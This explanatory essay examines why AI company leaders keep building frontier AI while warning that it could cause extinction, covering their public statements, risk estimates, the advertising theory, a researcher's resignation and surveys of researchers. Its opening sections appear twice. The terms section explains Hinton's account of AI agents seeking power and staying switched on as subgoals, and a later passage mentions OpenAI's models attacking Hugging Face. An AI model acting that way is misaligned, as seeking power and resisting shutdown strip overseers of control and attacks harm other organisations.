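# Why people keep building dangerous technology despite warnings: money, rivalry, status and belief in AI development

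## Who is building AI that they say could be catastrophic?

A small number of companies do most of the work of building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. The heads of all four have said in public, or signed a statement saying, that AI might cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale, and their companies are still building frontier AI.

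Economists, psychologists, sociologists and historians have offered explanations for why people build AI that they say could be catastrophic. The builders have offered their own, and some say that building it is the right thing to do despite the danger. To judge between these accounts, readers need to know a few terms and have an accurate record of who said what.

### Terms

Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word familiar, wrote of an intelligence that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains", a definition repeated in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*

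Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. The problem arises because engineers train a model on data and then find out what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. "We grow them more than we build them," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the inventors of the underlying methods, described one way this could go wrong in a public interview recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). An AI agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, much as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power and staying switched on are useful subgoals for almost any goal. On this account, a system given a harmless instruction could end up trying to dominate even if nobody gave it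 that goal.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

Two more terms come from economics. An externality is a harm that an action does to people other than the person who takes it. For example, a man who runs a leaf blower at seven on a Sunday morning gets a clean path but wakes his neighbors. A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If one person at a concert stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, until everyone is less comfortable with no better view than before, and nobody would gain by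 sitting down alone.

### The record

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, published a two-part essay on his blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He thought a system that did not care about people either way was more likely to wipe them out, in the course of doing something else, than a malevolent one. In the second part he asked governments to regulate the technology. He also said it might solve many of humanity's problems, though he did not consider this the default outcome. He thanked Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

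Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Musk and others. The University of Texas programme Ethics Unwrapped quotes him as saying that year that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies. Amodei later joined OpenAI, then left to found Anthropic.

Musk began warning publicly about AI in 2014, when he compared developing it to summoning a demon. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* (Pastis, 2023) collects his later warnings. At a meeting of US state governors in 2017, Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He argued that car accidents and faulty drugs harm a set of individuals but not society as a whole. He asked for regulation, and in the same year he said AI was a greater danger than North Korea. By then he had invested early in DeepMind and joined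 OpenAI's first board, which he left in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems.

The most widely cited warning came two months later. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it. So did DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, and xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque signed as the heads of two smaller AI companies. The signatories from Anthropic included its president, Daniela Amodei, and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*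 (2025), co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication, The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The sentence these people signed contains no probability or date, and it does not ask anyone to stop. A person can believe that the risk deserves the attention given to nuclear war and also that the best way to reduce it is to build the technology carefully. The March letter did ask for a pause, so Musk's decision to sign it is harder to reconcile with what he did next. He launched xAI less than six months later, as Fortune (2023) noted. Kyle Kosic, who joined xAI from OpenAI, gave as a reason that he saw "monopolization of AI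 by a couple of entities" as the biggest danger and thought another competitor would help.

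## Who is building AI that they say could be catastrophic?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do most of that work. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. The leaders of all four have publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale, but their companies continue to build it.

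Economists, psychologists, sociologists and historians have offered explanations for why people build something they say could be catastrophic. The builders have offered their own, and some say that building it is the right thing to do despite the danger. Judging between these explanations requires a few terms and an accurate record of who said what.

### Terms

Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word familiar, described it as an intelligence that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains" (quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*).

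Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. It arises because engineers train a model on data and then find out what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. "We grow them more than we build them," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. In a public interview recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, described one way alignment could fail. An AI agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, much as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining more power would help it achieve almost any goal, and so would staying switched on, since it can achieve nothing when it is off. On Hinton's account, an agent given a harmless instruction could therefore come to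 seek control, even if nobody gave it a wish to dominate.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

Two more terms come from economics. An externality is a harm that an action causes to people other than the person who takes it. For example, a man who runs a leaf blower at seven on a Sunday morning clears his path but wakes his neighbors. A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If one person at a concert stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, less comfortable and with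 no better view than before, but nobody gains by sitting down alone.

### The record

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, published a two-part essay on his blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He considered a malevolent machine less probable than one that was indifferent to people and wiped them out while doing something else. In the second part he asked governments to regulate the technology. He allowed that it might solve many of humanity's problems, though he did not consider this the default outcome. He thanked Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

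In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies, as quoted by the University of Texas programme Ethics Unwrapped. By the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others. Amodei later joined OpenAI, then left to found Anthropic.

*Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) collects Musk's public warnings about AI, which go back to 2014. At a meeting of US state governors in 2017, Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation. Car accidents and faulty drugs, by contrast, harm a set of individuals but not society as a whole, he argued. That year he also said AI was a greater danger than North Korea. At the time, he sat on OpenAI's first board, which he left in 2018, and he had been an early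 investor in DeepMind. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems.

Two months later, more of the industry backed a one-sentence warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg; OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba; and xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also signed, as did co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported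 that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The sentence these people signed gives no probability or date and does not ask anyone to stop. A person can think both that the risk deserves as much attention as nuclear war and that the best way to reduce it is to build the technology carefully. Musk's signature on the March letter, which did ask for a pause, is harder to reconcile with what he did next. He launched xAI less than six months later, as Fortune (2023) noted. Kyle Kosic, who joined xAI from OpenAI, gave a reason for welcoming another competitor, saying that the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities".

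By 2026 the warnings had become more urgent and the companies much larger. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions have the maturity to wield it. He also cautioned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In June, Anthropic published a paper that called for a coordinated slowdown or pause across countries. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* discussed that paper alongside the two companies' new models and their filings to sell shares to the public. Amodei said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* in September, days after the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon brought the subject to a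 mass audience.

Anthropic's prospectus followed in October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. They run to almost 70,000 words, against fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Both can be right, because the warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Amodei says elsewhere.

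In November an outside group concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The day before the company went public on 19 November, the Center for AI Safety, whose sentence Amodei had signed in 2023, released a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. The new statement has more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter.

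### What the risk estimates refer to

Three people's figures come up again and again, and they are not figures for the same event.

Dario Amodei's estimate is the broadest. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not say that the bad outcome meant extinction. In June 2026 he stood by a 10% to 25% chance that civilisation collapses and argued that Anthropic lowers that probability more than it raises it, according to the summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg.

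Musk has fairly consistently put the risk at 10% to 20%. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he gave this range for the chance that AI "goes bad" in an October 2024 statement, while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in 2025 about the annihilation of humanity, Musk said it was "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*. That July, just after releasing a new version of Grok, he said that AI would most likely be good. Axios reported that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the other possibility because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

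Hinton says explicitly that he means extinction. In July 2025 he put the chance at about 20% within 20 years, and agreed with his interviewer that this meant a 20% chance of everyone dying, not the certain death of a fifth of humanity. He has also given a range of 10% to 20%, counting from the arrival of superintelligence (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). According to Scribner, he repeated the range in August 2026 and added that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton also differs from the other two in his position. After selling his company to Google and working there for a decade, he left in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

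Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because the events and deadlines vary so much. The numbers also don't come from a model that someone else could check. But the speakers clearly do not regard the risk as negligible. Other leaders say the same without giving a figure. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" while saying he is optimistic, and Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who signed the 2023 statement, says that the odds of extinction are not zero, according to Fortune (2026).

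Many people in the industry disagree. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field and now the founder of AMI Labs, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have both dismissed the fear. People who think a technology is safe have no such reason to stop building it, so only the conduct of those who don't think it is safe needs special explanation.

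### Why the case is unusual

Companies building AI warn that it could be catastrophic, as outsiders do. In the familiar stories about dangerous products, such as cigarettes, the manufacturer denies what outsiders warn about. The harm from AI would also reach people beyond the companies' customers and those living nearby.

About eight billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction carries the same expected loss of life as 800 million certain deaths. Nearly all of that loss is an externality, because it falls on people other than the builders. But a factory owner can live away from the smoke, while someone who builds an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone runs the same risk of killing themselves and their children. Selfishness alone explains a good deal of pollution, but it does not obviously explain why anyone would take this risk.

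AI's risks are usually compared to those of aircraft. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. In the Bloomberg film of June 2026, transcribed by Cockatoo, Amodei attributed the risk to the technology itself and to the number of countries and companies involved, with new companies ready to fill any gap. He said an airline might be ten times safer than its competitors and still be unable to guarantee that it would never crash. Chang answered that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing.

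Both have a point, because they are talking about different choices. Chang's passenger can stay on the ground. Amodei assumes that the plane will take off whoever flies it. If that is true, a builder who quits still faces most of the risk and should weigh only the difference that quitting would make, but that assumption is one of the main points in dispute. The comparison also leaves out the eight billion people who face the risk without having chosen it.

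### Whose motives, and which explanations

The people and institutions behind AI have different motives. Hinton told Rogelberg that company owners want short-term profits, while researchers follow their curiosity from one small problem to the next, such as how to make a computer recognise what is in a picture, and do not start by thinking about the future of humanity. This is plausible for ordinary researchers, and Hinton was one himself. It fits the founders less well. Altman did start there in 2015, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's founders had concluded that such a significant technology needed careful builders. Investors are further from the work, and can spread their money over several companies and sell when they like. Governments' reasons include jobs, tax revenue and, in Washington, the fear of falling behind China, as Ethics Unwrapped sets out.

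The simplest explanation is that the warnings are insincere and serve to advertise a powerful product. If they are sincere, money may outweigh them, since the companies collect the profits but share the risk with the whole world. Rivalry could produce the same result without greed, as a collective action problem in which every company and country would prefer a slower pace but none dares to slow down alone. Some writers point to the status of being the person who built the most important machine in history. Others see a near-religious longing to create a new kind of mind, which in a few people extends to accepting that it might replace humanity. Psychologists would add that people tend to interpret evidence in favour of what they already want to do, and that their concern hardly grows as the number of possible victims rises from thousands to billions.

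Another view is that building AI is justified despite the danger. One argument for this is the potential benefits. Amodei has spoken of cures for most cancers and of a century of medical progress in five or ten years, according to CBS News, and a person who expects that may accept a real danger to get it. The other argument is that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it should be someone who is afraid of it.

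## Do the builders believe their own warnings?

When the head of an AI company says that AI might kill everyone, the warning may be advertising or it may be sincere. The speaker may also believe it the way most people believe they will die one day, without much effect on how they spend the week. How much their continued work on AI needs explaining depends on which is true, since there is no puzzle if they privately think the technology is safe.

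### The case that the warnings are advertising

A warning about a product's power can also be a boast. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI and predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He reads insiders' warnings of extinction as claims that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

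Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, listed more incentives to warn about AI in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those that release models openly. Fear also attracts attention easily and lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to reckless rivals. Ng thinks some people become alarmists without planning to: they make a mild remark about danger, get praise for it, say something stronger, and then feel bound to stay consistent. Such a person would sincerely believe the warnings, but for bad reasons. Ng says any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies.

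Other critics argue that the warnings mainly serve to distract. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declines to speculate about what the executives believe. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the industry with the cigarette companies, which fended off regulation in the 1950s by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies fend it off by flooding the debate with future risks. Marx makes the same point in *Generative AI is a societal disaster*, published in his newsletter Disconnect, arguing that the industry placed the threat in the future and presented today's AI as something to adopt at full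 speed.

The claim about investors is the easiest to check. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several analysts about it in September, shortly before Anthropic's expected share sale. Naveen Sarma of S&P said that the end of civilisation does not come up in meetings with investors. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the talk might even help, because if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments have to buy it to defend themselves, which makes optional spending compulsory. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute the other shareholders.

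Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. It raised $81 billion, more than any company had raised in a first share sale (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). So the warnings did not scare investors away, but it is less clear whether they attracted any, because the company's rapid growth also gave buyers a reason to invest. Ortutay lists a possible regulatory crackdown and growing public hostility to AI among the things that made some investors nervous, and talk of extinction could easily add to both.

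Even if the warnings did raise the share price, that would be weak evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders believe them, because an honest company would benefit as much as a dishonest one. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts this and treats the warnings as possibly both alarm and advertising. Telling alarm from advertising requires looking at what people said before they could profit, what they say in private and what they have given up.

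### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

Amodei's warnings go back furthest. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites the 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley was speaking to colleagues,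 so he can't have been trying to impress the public. His account also suggests that OpenAI's leaders differed widely in how worried they were.

The evidence on Altman is weaker. His essay calling superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity predates OpenAI, but only by months, and he may already have had a company in mind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* that they told Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also concede that cynicism about chief executives has some merit. When Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and several other concerns, but not the threat he had written about in 2015.

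That omission is some evidence against the advertising theory. If extinction were a good sales pitch, a congressional hearing would have been a good place to use it, but Altman apparently thought he had more to lose than gain by raising it there. Others with a great deal of AI to sell, such as Zuckerberg and Huang, have dismissed the fear altogether. The industry's paid advertising is not about doom either. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with AI helping people organise a book club or write a child's fan letter.

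Yudkowsky and Soares offer critics the more basic reply that executives' motives have no bearing on how a superintelligent machine would behave. They are right, so exposing an executive as a hypocrite cannot settle how large the danger is. But their reply does not help show what the executives believe.

Early warnings show that a belief did not begin as a sales pitch, but they don't show that the person still holds it. Someone can stop believing something over ten years and keep repeating it because it has become useful. A costly signal is stronger evidence. This is an act that people are unlikely to take unless they hold the belief, because they could lose a lot by it. Daniel Kokotajlo gave one in 2024 when, according to Alexander, he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

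### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

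Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well, but believed that nobody else would act as responsibly as they would and that they therefore had to get there first. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". In his experience, many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admitted to fear in private. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces his posts.

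Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that this work was inadequate for the pressure it faced, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a race might later pressure people into skipping steps in the oversight process. He also said that the company sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

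Axios also reported that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon left after four, weeks before one of the largest share sales in history was due. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of not taking the danger seriously enough, and he raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving AI models, which was unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

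The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A few days later Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, as reported in *I Agree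 With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's account of the affair.

Many people took all this for publicity. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called the episode part of a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that several AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo points out, this shows that Coxon had spoken to the press beforehand, as people who leave with a message usually do. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a discussion in which editors at the technology site TechCrunch also debated the timing. Kirsten Korosec suggested that frightening disclosures might unintentionally show off a model's ability, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Sean O'Kane answered that the recent incidents,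 including the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, did not look like polished publicity and suggested to him that the companies did not fully understand how their models behave.

The publicity theory doesn't explain Coxon's actions well. He gave up the shares that a publicity campaign would have made more valuable, and he urged other researchers to call for different conditions. He became famous, which some people want more than money, but he could have had both by waiting two months.

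Hubinger's statement is harder to judge because he stayed at Anthropic and presumably owns shares. But a company that wants to look powerful and responsible has no obvious reason to announce that it lacks a plan for controlling its future products. If Singh is right, investors would not have minded, so the admission may have done Hubinger and Anthropic little harm, but it would still be an odd thing to invent. The 10% figure, however, is Hubinger's personal estimate, not the company's, and it does not come from a calculation that anyone could check.

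A person can believe that AI developers are afraid without agreeing that they are right to be. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the prospect of extinction by 2030 is absurd. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that some of Coxon's claims are speculative and some fall outside his expertise, but he considers Coxon well placed to report what many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

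The size of his audience does not make Coxon more credible. His first post had 169 million views within five days, whereas Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centres in the months before Coxon's post. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

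### What surveys of researchers can show

Hubinger wrote "we" without having polled his colleagues. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers in general, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer, in October 2023, was about 5%. That survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the respondents had never seen anything like the models of 2026. In the 2024 round, which Alexander cites, more than half of 1,580 researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

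In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports their analysis of 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and collected free-text answers rather than probabilities. Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3.4% named existential risk. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). In answer to another question, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

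These findings are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. A researcher who has hardly thought about extinction will usually give a number if asked for one, and 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". O'Donovan and colleagues make a related criticism of AI Impacts, arguing that asking researchers to forecast catastrophe treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate its methods.

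Someone has to sort the answers to an open question, and the sorting affects the result. The London team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) separately from existential risk, along with "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to the 3.4% for existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a minority, but considerably larger than the headline figure. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she sorted most of the answers by hand, and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgment.

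Small changes in wording affect people's answers even when the question asks for a number. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that the cause would be humans losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10%, as Nolan notes. These answers are inconsistent as forecasts of the same catastrophe, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The more specific question probably helped people imagine how the disaster might happen. A difference of a few percentage points between surveys is therefore very weak evidence of what researchers believe.

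A smaller survey shows how the same people can seem worried or unworried, depending on which result is quoted. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

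Field also found that respondents who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that its users could always turn it off and that others overstated the risks. Those who thought of it as an agent with its own drives tended to take catastrophe seriously. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's point that power is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. Field infers that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, but people who find the idea implausible may also not bother to read about it.

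None of these surveys shows what people at the frontier companies think. In the London survey, 77% of respondents came from universities and research organisations, and Field's sample included only about 18 people from industry. Most industry researchers do not work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Frontier companies attract people who already expect AI to become extremely powerful, and such people worry more. Among the London respondents who considered human-level AI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. If nearly all of a company's staff hold that belief, they could be much more frightened than the field as a whole, and they could also be wrong in a way that the rest of the field is not.

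Most of what is known about the views of the companies' staff comes from people who chose to speak. Marks described his colleagues' views, and more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. This is good evidence that the fear is common, but it can't be used to estimate how common, because employees who are not afraid have little reason to say so publicly.

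### Belief without the matching mood

Even if many of the builders do believe their warnings, some of them don't sound like people who expect to die. In 2015, Altman said that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Musk has said he is somewhat reconciled to a bad outcome because he would like to be around to see it.

The economist Bryan Caplan called this sort of mismatch a "missing mood". Writing about politics in 2016, he argued that many positions imply an emotion. For example, someone who supports a war as a terrible necessity should grieve for the innocent people it will kill. If he is excited instead, he probably did not reach his view by weighing the harm. By the same reasoning, someone who sees a serious chance of extinction but has concluded that building AI is the least bad option should sound burdened by it. A cheerful tone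 suggests that he agrees the danger exists but has never really taken it in. Scope neglect, the tendency for concern to grow little or not at all as the number of people harmed grows, would make that easier.

Coxon made a very similar point about OpenAI, writing that its staff had not deeply internalised the stakes. He also asked researchers at all the laboratories to consider what the next few years would "actually feel like", and so to supply the missing mood.

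But a person's tone is poor evidence of what they feel. People who work with danger often joke about it, and their fear tends to fade with familiarity even when they still believe in the danger. Executives also have good reason to look calm in public. If Coxon is right that they express fear in private, their public calm hides it. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as anxious to the point of paranoia, constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release, which suggests that he felt the danger he warned about.

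A missing mood may therefore partly explain Altman and Musk, but it does not explain Amodei. Just before he said he agreed with Coxon, he had published an essay in favour of slowing down, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, and nothing changed. Amodei holds that Anthropic lowers the risk by taking part, and someone who believes that could be very frightened and still keep developing AI. Although he and Coxon described the danger in much the same terms, Coxon left the industry, and Amodei took Anthropic public ten weeks later.

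## When have people gone on with dangerous technologies, and when have they stopped?

Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger of AI but made opposite choices. People who worked on earlier dangerous technologies also had to choose. Physicists kept working on the atomic bomb after its original purpose had gone, President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb against the advice of a committee of leading scientists, and General Motors put lead in petrol after several scientists warned it of the danger. But geneticists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974, and governments and chemical companies gave up the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. In 2024 a group of biologists asked their field not to create a new kind of bacterium.

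An explanation of why people build dangerous technologies also has to account for the times they stopped. Greed alone can't explain their choices if companies have sometimes abandoned profitable products, nor can curiosity alone if scientists have sometimes decided against running an interesting experiment.

### The atomic bomb after Germany gave up

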